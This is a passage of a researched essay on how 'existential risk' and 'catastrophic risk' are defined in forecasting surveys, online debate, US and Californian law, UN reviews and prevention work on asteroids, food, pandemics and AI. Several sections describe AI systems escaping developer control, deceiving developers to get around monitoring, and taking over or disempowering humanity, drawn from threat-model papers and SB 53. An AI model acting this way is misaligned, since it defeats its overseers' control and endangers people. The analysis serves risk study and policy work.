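The wording of a question can change people's estimates even when the outcome is the same. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when the question used percentages and roughly 1 in 15 million when it used odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The two versions also gave different examples of everyday probabilities, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

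That effect is larger than any real disagreement in this field. In reply to a comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the results greatly. The institute had not tested the experts in this way, so it is unknown how much their 3 percent estimate for human extinction from AI depends on the format.

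In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way in which AI could lead to that outcome. The 2022 survey had produced the same medians.

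Mentioning loss of control may have helped respondents imagine how the disaster would happen. They may also have favoured round numbers, in which case a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. Either way, a twofold difference between two AI surveys' estimates is weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

Risk estimates can depend more on who answers than on either kind of wording. The tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. The medians differ by a factor of more than 12 under a single definition, though the top fifth was only five people.

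### Skeptics and worried forecasters

The institute followed up the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree so much about AI. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

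This time the main question was about "existential catastrophe", defined as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The definition is exact and includes one outcome in which humanity survives, but it excludes a prosperous tyranny, however long it lasts.

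Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes. One question asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. Another combined three outcomes: extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Worried | Ratio | Difference |
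|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Death of over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the same group within about 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups agree more about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. The ratio between the groups' estimates shrinks at every step, which supports this conclusion. But the difference in percentage points grows when the set of outcomes gets wider, and falls below its original size only when the period gets longer. Estimates of 7.6 and 35 percent are still very different for somebody deciding how worried to be this century.

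Extending the period narrows the gap between the groups because the skeptics mostly expected the same sort of trouble, but later. They put 20 percent on a bad outcome between 2200 and 3023, while the worried group put 1 percent on that period and 35 percent on the years before 2100. There had been a hint of this in a survey after the tournament, in which participants estimated the chance of extinction if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 1 percent by 2100 to 3 percent by 2200, and the experts' from 6 to 7 percent.

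Both groups had the same official definition, so it can't explain the 167-fold gap in the first row. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause, since the participants could summarize each other's arguments well. The groups differed widely on the chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, with a median of 0.02 percent among the skeptics and 12 percent in the other group. But the skeptics gave a higher chance, 4 percent against 2, that people's misuse of AI would make life much worse. "Skeptic" is therefore a misleading name for people whose doubts were mostly about extinction. One of them wrote that a 1 percent risk was high.

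A few of the changes in forecasts during the study reflected how participants categorized outcomes. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and one did so partly by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". That person may have been just as worried as before, despite the lower forecast.

The study's definition handles takeover worst. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, but some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, admits that the definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good.

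### What the newer results can settle

Tournament participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the figures are a poor guide to what anyone believes now. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, reports the same forecasts. The forecasts are still useful for showing how much one group's answers change with the question.

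Some of the short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

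That is at most weak evidence for the experts' higher estimates of risk. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. A forecaster could also underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that killing everyone is hard. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will include events that bear more directly on the danger, but the results can't show what people meant by "existential risk".

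### "X-risk" and "doom"

Outside formal studies people rarely define the outcome at all. AI researchers often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, complains that this hides what they expect. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

The post's example is a future in which AI leaves humanity the Solar System and takes the rest of the four billion reachable galaxies. Many people wouldn't call that doom, since everyone might live well. The post argues that it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity has lost nearly all of what it could have had. So a 20 percent P(doom) is compatible with a 90 to 98 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

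The post's title refers to the "motte and bailey", a debating trick in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Here the safer claim is that doom is unlikely, and the bolder one is that humanity will probably keep most of its potential. The post cites an interview in which Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic put his "x-risk" at 0 to 10 percent. That is a common sort of estimate if he meant extinction but, according to the post, an unusually optimistic one if he meant Bostrom's concept.

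The comments bear out the complaint about "doom", though they also show that "x-risk" is no clearer:

- One person would swap the two words, so that "x-risk" means everyone dies and "doom" means a bad future that people may survive.
- Another treats "doom" from AI and existential catastrophe from AI as synonyms, but counts only losses of more than 99.999 percent of humanity's potential.
- A third thinks "doom" could include a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would make it likelier than existential catastrophe for anyone who expects a recovery.
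- A fourth objects that AI descended from human work could count as "Earth-originating intelligent life" under Bostrom's definition, so losing the galaxies to it need not be a catastrophe at all.

The invented forecaster could report a P(doom) of 1 percent or 8 percent and an "x-risk" of 1 percent or 48 percent, depending on how each term is defined. Each of these definitions has some support in this discussion.

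Some people in the exchange also disagreed about what is likely to happen. One thought that an AI able to take over the universe would almost always wipe people out, so futures with a protected Solar System were too rare to matter. The post answered that such an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, but a great deal by leaving humanity the galaxies. If the first person is right, extinction and existential catastrophe have nearly the same probability, and the choice of word makes little difference. The post's figures depend on the second view. But the post also objects to letting a forecast settle what a word means, since people with different forecasts then can't understand each other.

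The post proposes dropping "doom" and giving one probability for extinction and another for permanent disempowerment. This would clear up most of the confusion, but it would leave a disagreement about values. One commenter expected AI systems to look after the universe better than people would, and so worried about doom but not about "x-risk". That person could accept every probability in the post and still see no reason to prevent the outcome it warns about.

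## What definitions do laws and public bodies use?

Legislators usually define a law's main terms in its text, because the officials who carry it out can't ask them what they meant. The US Congress defined "existential risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a large defence bill.

### Extinction in one definition, power grids in another

Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) now defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

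Congress therefore limited "existential risk" to extinction. Permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, the other outcomes in Ord's concept, can still count as global catastrophic risks, since either would set civilization back. But the definition of global catastrophic risk has no condition about recovery, so a permanent collapse gets the same legal label as one the world recovers from in fifty years.

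US law also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", more loosely than the term suggests. The bill first introduced in Congress covered threats that could harm or destroy civilization "at the global scale, or lead to human extinction". Congress later removed the references to global scale and human extinction and added the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems vital to the United States. Read literally, the enacted definition includes a cyberattack that ruins the American power grid and does no damage abroad. This looks like Sartori's conceptual stretching, in which the word stays the same while its content blurs. Congress probably didn't intend the definition to be this broad, because *Senate Report 117-254* describes the bill's subject as risks to civilization "at the global scale".

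These details have little practical effect, because the Act mostly requires reports and plans. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must give Congress an assessment every ten years, with expert estimates of "cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk" over the next 30 years. The wording doesn't clearly require a separate figure for extinction, so a single number could cover both kinds of risk. The Act also requires a strategy for providing food, water, shelter and other basic needs in the United States after a "catastrophic incident". That term covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", so the duty to plan for survivors doesn't depend on the definition of existential risk.

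### How RAND applied the Act

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency requested the first assessment from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the department. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

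Willis and colleagues quote Congress's extinction-only definition and then widen it. They point out that some researchers take extinction to mean that nobody is left, while others count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, as the 2022 forecasting tournament did. People also disagree about whether humanity would still exist if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers or had lost their free will to a manipulative force. To allow for such disagreements, Willis and colleagues interpret existential risk as involving well-being and stable institutions as well as deaths. At one point they describe it as a permanent end of human potential, which is close to Bostrom's broader definition.

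They assess four kinds of consequence, rather than deaths alone, because a disaster might kill relatively few people and still destroy governments and bring civil society to a halt.

| Consequence | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | From millions or fewer to billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Damage to the natural systems people depend on | From minor degradation to destruction |
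| Societal instability | Economic losses and failures of government | By degree |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, relationships or control over one's surroundings | From slight to complete |

Willis and colleagues chose not to define the last category precisely. Two officials might therefore rate a prosperous but permanent tyranny differently, but the framework would at least prompt both to consider it. Willis and colleagues also list "human disempowerment" among the most significant possible consequences of AI, although it is not an existential risk under the statute unless it leads to extinction.

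The Act asked for expert estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues decided not to focus on probabilities and give them only for some hazards. They expect a supereruption about once in 15,000 years, call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and report estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent. A tighter definition would not have narrowed that range much, because researchers disagree about whether a nuclear war of any severity will happen.

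Willis and colleagues also have low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether humanity would recover from a collapse of civilization. This is a good argument for Congress's decision to leave permanent collapse out of its definition of "existential risk". If the statute had included it, officials would have had to classify disasters by whether humanity would recover, which experts can't establish in advance.

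### One UN office, several definitions

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has not settled on one meaning of existential risk either. Willis and colleagues say its definition covers extinction and "the irreversible end of development". They quote a paper submitted to the office that describes existential risks simply as extinction events.

A more recent review, which the office commissioned with the International Science Council, uses yet another definition. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, report that of the several definitions in use, "none are settled nor universally adopted". They find broad agreement only on a "common-sense understanding" of how large these risks are. For their own review they adopt two working definitions:

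- *Existential risks* are potential hazards that could directly or indirectly cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide".
- *Global catastrophic risks* are unusual events with less severe global effects. They could kill at least 10 percent of the world's population or change humanity's future course, but recovery is possible.

These definitions leave out a stable worldwide tyranny that never ends. It is neither extinction nor collapse, so it is not an existential risk, and if nobody can recover from it, it isn't a global catastrophic risk either. The relationship between the two terms is also unclear. In their introduction, Sundaram and Mani treat existential risk as a special case of global catastrophic risk, but their working definition makes global catastrophes less severe than existential ones, so the two categories don't overlap. An official adding up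 the two risks would need to know which reading was correct to avoid counting extinction twice.

The review's introduction sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10 percent of the world's population and "up to as much as 25%". These are two separate minimums rather than a range. The Global Challenges Foundation suggested 10 percent in 2016, and Kemp and colleagues use 25 percent. Sundaram and Mani call the 10 percent figure arbitrary but useful as shorthand.

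Whether a past disaster counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4 percent of humanity, so it falls short of both thresholds. COVID-19, with between 7 and 20 million deaths, falls much further short. Yet the 1918 pandemic passes the older threshold of 10 million deaths, and on the higher estimate COVID-19 does too. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so by the older threshold a global catastrophe can happen every year. By contrast, Sundaram and Mani think only two events may have reached 10 percent, the Black Death and a much-disputed population crash after a prehistoric volcanic eruption.

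Governments can often act without settling on a definition of existential risk, because most existing rules concern a particular hazard. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons regardless of how many people an attack would kill. Asteroid warnings depend on the probability of an impact, and nobody has to decide first whether it would be a global catastrophe. In January 2025, an international network of astronomers began sharing information with governments about the asteroid 2024 YR4 because its chance of hitting the Earth had passed 1 percent.

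### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's legislature avoided "existential risk" when it defined the harm in its 2025 law on advanced AI, known as SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
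- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times the Californian threshold of 50 deaths, yet both are used to define something "catastrophic". The lower threshold still covers the worst cases, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing everyone in one incident.

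The number is more a product of negotiation than of science. In July 2025, an analysis for a committee of the California Assembly described a version of the bill with a threshold of 100 people, and by September the Assembly was considering a version with a threshold of 50. Halving the number did little to change which imaginable AI disasters qualify, since a successful biological attack could easily exceed either threshold. Having a fixed number matters more to a company, because the company can compare a possible accident with it.

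But the law still requires judgment, because its threshold specifies how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. A developer can't count the deaths in an accident that hasn't happened, so it has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" and whether its model's contribution would be material too.

A federal law could introduce another definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). The bill grew out of a longer draft that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. That provision could have suspended SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk.

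Fixed definitions can also become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supports the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that independent verifiers should check AI companies instead. California has partly addressed this problem. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that SB 53 covers. This annual review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the threshold will remain at 50 deaths unless the legislature changes it.

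### When a judge has to read the words

When a statute defines a term, US judges apply that definition. Otherwise, they normally presume that a word has its ordinary meaning, unless the context indicates otherwise. A judge reading the 2022 Act would therefore apply its definition of "existential risk", even if most people use the term differently. But Congress did not define "human extinction" or "human civilization", so a case about uploaded minds or a few thousand survivors would depend on how people ordinarily understand those words.

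Leaving "existential risk" undefined would cause more trouble, because people also use it for threats to industries, villages and island states. Judges also cannot assume that the public reads a law the way it reads a newspaper. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), which reports five studies with 4,365 participants in total, found that people pay close attention to the kind of text they are reading and often take terms in a law to have technical meanings. Reading "existential risk" as a technical term would be of little help, because its technical meanings conflict.

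The question has become more important because judges now more often have the final say on what an ambiguous law means. Martínez (2025) explains in *Traditional and Computational Canons* that the Supreme Court has overturned *Chevron* deference and told courts to use every tool they have to resolve ambiguities in a law. Under the old doctrine, judges accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. If a lawsuit ever depended on the 2022 Act, the Department of Homeland Security could therefore not count on a judge to accept RAND's wider interpretation. Such a lawsuit is unlikely, since the Act mostly requires officials to write documents. A lawsuit over SB 53 is easier to imagine, because companies that break that law can face civil penalties.

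### Outcomes that fall outside the count

The same event can fall under quite different legal headings, or under none.

| Event | US Act of 2022 | Sundaram and Mani's working definitions | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Existential risk | Existential risk | Catastrophic risk, if an AI model contributes in one of the listed ways |
| Civilization collapses for good, with survivors | Global catastrophic risk | Existential risk | The same condition applies |
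| A permanent world tyranny takes power with few deaths | Global catastrophic risk, if it counts as harm to civilization | Fits neither definition | Probably not covered |
| A pandemic kills 100 million people | Probably a global catastrophic risk | Below 10 percent, so only if it changes humanity's course | Covered only if an AI model contributes in one of the listed ways |
| An AI system carries out a cyberattack without oversight, and 60 people die | Not a global catastrophic risk | Not covered | Catastrophic risk |

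The Californian law is the easiest of the three to apply, but it covers the least. If an AI model contributed to a hundred separate attacks that each killed 40 people and damaged little property, 4,000 people would die without any single incident passing the threshold. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never involve an incident, since people would lose their influence through many ordinary business decisions.

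Tyranny is a harder case, because SB 53 excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". A state has an obvious reason to write this exception, since it can't easily regulate the national government. But a regime that wanted to use AI to stay in power permanently would probably start by making its actions lawful.

California partly makes up for these gaps by requiring companies to report certain events before anyone has died. A developer must report within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Regulators would still judge the seriousness of the deception by the deaths and damage it could cause, so deception that could lead only to a loss of human control that killed no one might not qualify.

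Legislators could consider how long a disaster lasts as well as how many people it kills. Willis and colleagues rate how long a disruption would last, with "centuries or more" as the highest category. Nobody can prove that a dictatorship or a collapse will be permanent, but an expert could estimate the chance that it lasts a hundred years. A statute could use that estimate as a rough substitute for permanence, and it would then cover a long tyranny that kills few people. Legislators would still have to decide which governments count as tyrannies.

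## Has the broad concept led to specific prevention?

A law that defines existential risk may lead only to reports, so a harder test of the concept is whether it has helped anyone prevent a particular disaster. Four efforts are old enough to judge: the search for dangerous asteroids, research on growing food without sunlight, planning for extreme pandemics, and work to stop AI from causing a catastrophe. The people involved may have needed the broad concept, or a narrower one may have been enough.

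### Counting asteroids

In 1994 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and a few left scars larger than the Earth in its atmosphere. Astronomy (2025) describes this as a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to look for asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact would be a global catastrophe. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, some 20 percent of the total. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, so it had no part in Congress's decision.

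That search is nearly complete. NASA counts 874 known asteroids of this size and estimates that 50 are left to find, so astronomers have found about 95 percent. Once they find an asteroid, they can work out its path and either rule out an impact for the coming decades or warn of one, though finding it doesn't itself prevent an impact. If the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the rest, the chance that one will take us by surprise is about a fifteenth of what it was in 1998.

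In 2005 Congress set NASA a second target of finding 90 percent of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. One of these could destroy a city but would not threaten civilization. NASA missed the deadline and had found only about 45 percent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40 percent of an estimated 25,000, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. NASA is relying on a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. It was still in development in October, when NASA (2026) announced that its sunshade was ready. The telescope should launch in 2028 and needs 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 percent target, so even if all goes well NASA will be about twenty years late.

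Asteroid deflection has also progressed. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera reached the pair in November 2026. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, describes Hera's first images, which show a crater across the full width of one side. But DART was a test, and nobody has a spacecraft ready to deflect a real threat.

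Congress told NASA to find a set percentage of the asteroids above a set size, a target astronomers can check. None of this work required anyone to decide what humanity's potential is. The choice of one kilometre did depend on an idea of global catastrophe, and it made sense to look for the largest asteroids first. But somebody guided only by existential risk would worry far more about the 50 large asteroids still undiscovered than about the 14,000 or so undiscovered smaller ones, and Congress turned to the smaller ones next.

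### Food without sunlight

The field's own ideas had much more influence on research into feeding people after a disaster that darkens the sky. Jehn and colleagues found that this was the only one of the smaller research clusters that started from the field's foundational works. In 2015 the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book about how humanity could survive several years without normal harvests. They proposed growing mushrooms on dead trees, feeding natural gas to edible bacteria, and extracting nutrients from leaves. Denkenberger later founded a research group, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Later studies have looked at growing seaweed and at converting paper mills to turn wood fibre into sugar.

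So far the research has mainly produced estimates of how much food each method could supply, how fast and at what cost. These estimates are useful because a government that waited until the sky went dark to study the question would have only a few months of food stocks to rely on while it learned. But there is no clear example of a government that has made such foods part of its emergency plans. The food strategy required by the US Act of 2022 doesn't commit anyone to using seaweed or bacteria as food.

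The concept probably helped here. Most people who work on food security prepare for droughts and price shocks, while someone worried about the permanent loss of civilization has a stronger reason to ask what happens if nearly all harvests fail for years. But a nuclear winter could starve billions of people, which would justify the research even if the survivors were certain to recover. The research needs a category broad enough to include asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war as causes, and permanent tyranny doesn't belong in it.

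### What counts as a catastrophic pandemic?

In 2017, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tried to adapt the concept to biosecurity by proposing a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks". It defined them as events in which a natural, accidental or deliberate outbreak leads to a sudden and extraordinary disaster that governments and the private sector together cannot control. The definition is based on this failure of control and sets no minimum number of deaths.

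Others used different thresholds. In the same year Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published a study of whether biosecurity is a cost-effective way to prevent human extinction. In 2020 Gregory Lewis, writing for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, defined the new term by great worldwide damage that endangers humanity's long-term course. His definition is much closer to Bostrom's.

| What makes the risk catastrophic | Does COVID-19 qualify? | What the definition favours |
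|---|---|---|
| Nobody can control the outbreak | Arguably | Faster detection, vaccines and public health systems that can grow quickly |
| It endangers humanity's long-term course | Almost certainly not | Defences against the worst pandemics, especially engineered ones |
| It could kill everyone | No | Defences against weapons far deadlier than any natural disease |

The priorities overlap, since faster vaccines would help against any of these. They differ most when money is short. A health ministry using the first definition would have good reason to prepare for another COVID-19, while a donor using the third might leave that to the ministry and fund work on engineered pathogens.

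The most specific result came from asking which traits would let a germ cause such a disaster. In 2018 a Johns Hopkins team concluded that the most likely candidates were viruses that spread through the air and store their genes as RNA, which mutates readily. It warned against relying on fixed lists of known agents. Less than two years later, a previously unknown virus of this kind caused COVID-19. Governments still failed to contain the pandemic, so this is a success for research more than for prevention. The team used a definition that specified what would go wrong, and did not need to compare a pandemic with a stagnant civilization.

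### An outcome without a cause

AI is the hardest case. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement signed by many prominent researchers and company leaders. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement referred only to extinction, the narrowest outcome available, which doesn't assume that humanity should settle the galaxy. Critics complained that it didn't explain how extinction would happen. Cristianini, in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, was willing to work on reducing the risk, but thought the statement was bound to cause alarm as worded and should be more specific. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, called for less discussion of what people should fear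 and more of what they should do. It also expressed doubt that a society that neglected the harms AI was already causing would manage future ones any better.

This criticism was partly unfair. A statement of 22 words can't contain a plan, and its purpose was to win attention. But the criticism shows that a precise outcome is not enough to guide anyone. "Asteroid" identifies both a cause and a mechanism, a collision with the Earth. "Extinction from AI" could mean that terrorists use a chatbot to make a virus, that a system escapes its developer, or that a military computer starts a nuclear war. An official who wanted to help would need to know which of these to work on, and couldn't learn that from a more exact definition of extinction.

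Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that researchers can reduce existential risk by dealing with tangible and pressing problems, without making existential risk a priority. It accepts that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention, but warns that such an emotive subject could backfire. The argument holds where one measure helps with both pressing problems and existential risk, as better security against hackers does. It is weaker for measures that only an extreme danger could justify, such as halting the development of a profitable technology, which few people would do to prevent accidents that insurance can cover.

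### From an end state to a list of tasks

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper, describes five scenarios that all eventually end in human extinction. They begin with terrorists, an asteroid, a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, a proxy war, and an AI that learns unexpectedly fast. To find actions that could prevent extinction, one has to work backwards through the steps that lead to it, and researchers have developed two methods for this.

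The first, *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), breaks a scenario into three parts. One is the critical system that fails, meaning something people need to survive in their present numbers and way of life, such as the food supply or the body's organs. Another is the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, such as winds, air travel or computer networks. The last is the reason nobody prevented or limited the disaster, which may lie with individuals, institutions or relations between countries.

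The third part often changes what needs doing. Two pandemics could involve the same virus and spread through the same airports, but one might start because a government spent too little on animal health and the other because a laboratory had poor safety rules. Better farm inspections would not prevent the second. Avin and colleagues admit that including all these failures would make their tables difficult to produce, because each scenario would split into many.

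The second method is the one in *Defence in Depth*. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg ask how a danger could get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The probability of extinction from a given danger is then

p = c × g × e.

- c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
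- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, if it happens.
- e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Both papers use a large asteroid as an example, so it is easy to compare what each method recommends.

| Method | Step | What happens with an asteroid | What people could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Failure of prevention | Nobody has the technology to deflect it | Develop a way to deflect asteroids |
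| Avin and colleagues | Global spread | Dust travels around the world | Very little |
| Avin and colleagues | Critical system | Crops fail for lack of sunlight | Prepare foods that don't need sunlight |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Prevention | The danger is natural, so no person can be persuaded to stop | Search for asteroids and deflect them |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Response | The damage is global from the start | Very little |
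| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Resilience | The Earth becomes a place where people can't grow food | Secure food production and build shelters |

The two methods lead to the same tasks but are useful for different decisions. The first shows that a food programme would also help after a super-eruption or a nuclear war, so the programme may be worth more than someone thinking only about asteroids would assume. Avin and colleagues add that helping with several dangers doesn't by itself make a measure a priority, since its cost and its chance of working also matter.

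The second method helps to divide a budget for one danger. Suppose a large asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century (c), the catastrophe is certain to become global (g), and a global catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in extinction (e). The risk of extinction is then 1 in 100,000. Halving c through better surveys, or e through better food supplies, reduces it to 1 in 200,000, and doing both reduces it to 1 in 400,000. A costly emergency programme that lowered g from 100 to 90 percent would remove only a tenth of the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending on prevention and resilience for asteroids. They would expect response to be an important part of the defence against an epidemic, because an epidemic grows step by step and an early response can do much more good.

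Neither method uses the full breadth of existential risk. Avin and colleagues study disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, whether or not the loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside every existential catastrophe except extinction. They include the collapse of civilization only as a loss of abilities that might leave people unable to survive the next disaster.

Their formula could also cover permanent tyranny if e were redefined as the probability that a worldwide dictatorship never ends. Prevention would then mean stopping anyone from taking over the world, response would mean resisting while some countries were still free, and resilience would mean making sure that a regime that did take over could still fall. A broad concept can therefore still lead to specific measures, but someone has to work them out separately for each outcome.

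### Two maps of AI disasters

Researchers attempted something similar for AI in two papers from 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to clarify what people mean by "loss of control" over AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which they used to measure both how severe a disaster would be and how hard it would be to stop.

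They sorted loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers mishaps that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. It starts at the level of an existential catastrophe, which they define as Ord does.

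The lower border is set in dollars, but the upper one is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of "existential catastrophe" in the literature. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall between the two borders, and the other four are all cases of human extinction. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain. As a result, the upper border in practice separates extinction from the other scenarios, although they took it from the broad definition.

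The border between bounded and strict loss of control also has little effect on what Stix and colleagues recommend. For both, they propose that developers and governments look closely at where they use an AI system, what it can reach from there, and what it has permission to do. An AI that schedules hospital appointments, for instance, does not need permission to delete patients' records. They chose these measures because researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let an AI escape control, but anybody can restrict its permissions today. The category of strict loss of control does serve one purpose in their argument. Such a disaster could start in one country and ruin all of them, which gives every government a reason to care about AI safety elsewhere.

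Chin (2025) begins *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* by objecting that people mostly describe extinction from AI vaguely, without concrete steps. Chin then traces six kinds of danger from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences, and marks the points where someone could intervene. Four of the six show how much the tasks of prevention differ.

| Danger | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where to intervene |
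|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | An AI tool that can help design pathogens | Someone releases a pathogen | Mass injury and death | Limit what the tool can do, and prepare for a pandemic |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Stop development before AI can do dangerous amounts of AI research by itself |
| Gradual loss of control | AI that can do most jobs | AI replaces human workers | People lose their autonomy | Manage how society adopts AI, and make sure people's needs are met |
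| International conflict | Tension from a race to develop AI | Almost any incident | War | Improve relations between the rival countries |

This answers the critics of the 2023 statement better than a new definition would. It shows, for example, that limiting a model's abilities is a sensible defence against a biological attack but a poor one against gradual loss of control, because people want the abilities that replace workers. The other two dangers, cyberattacks and environmental damage from data centres, again call for different measures.

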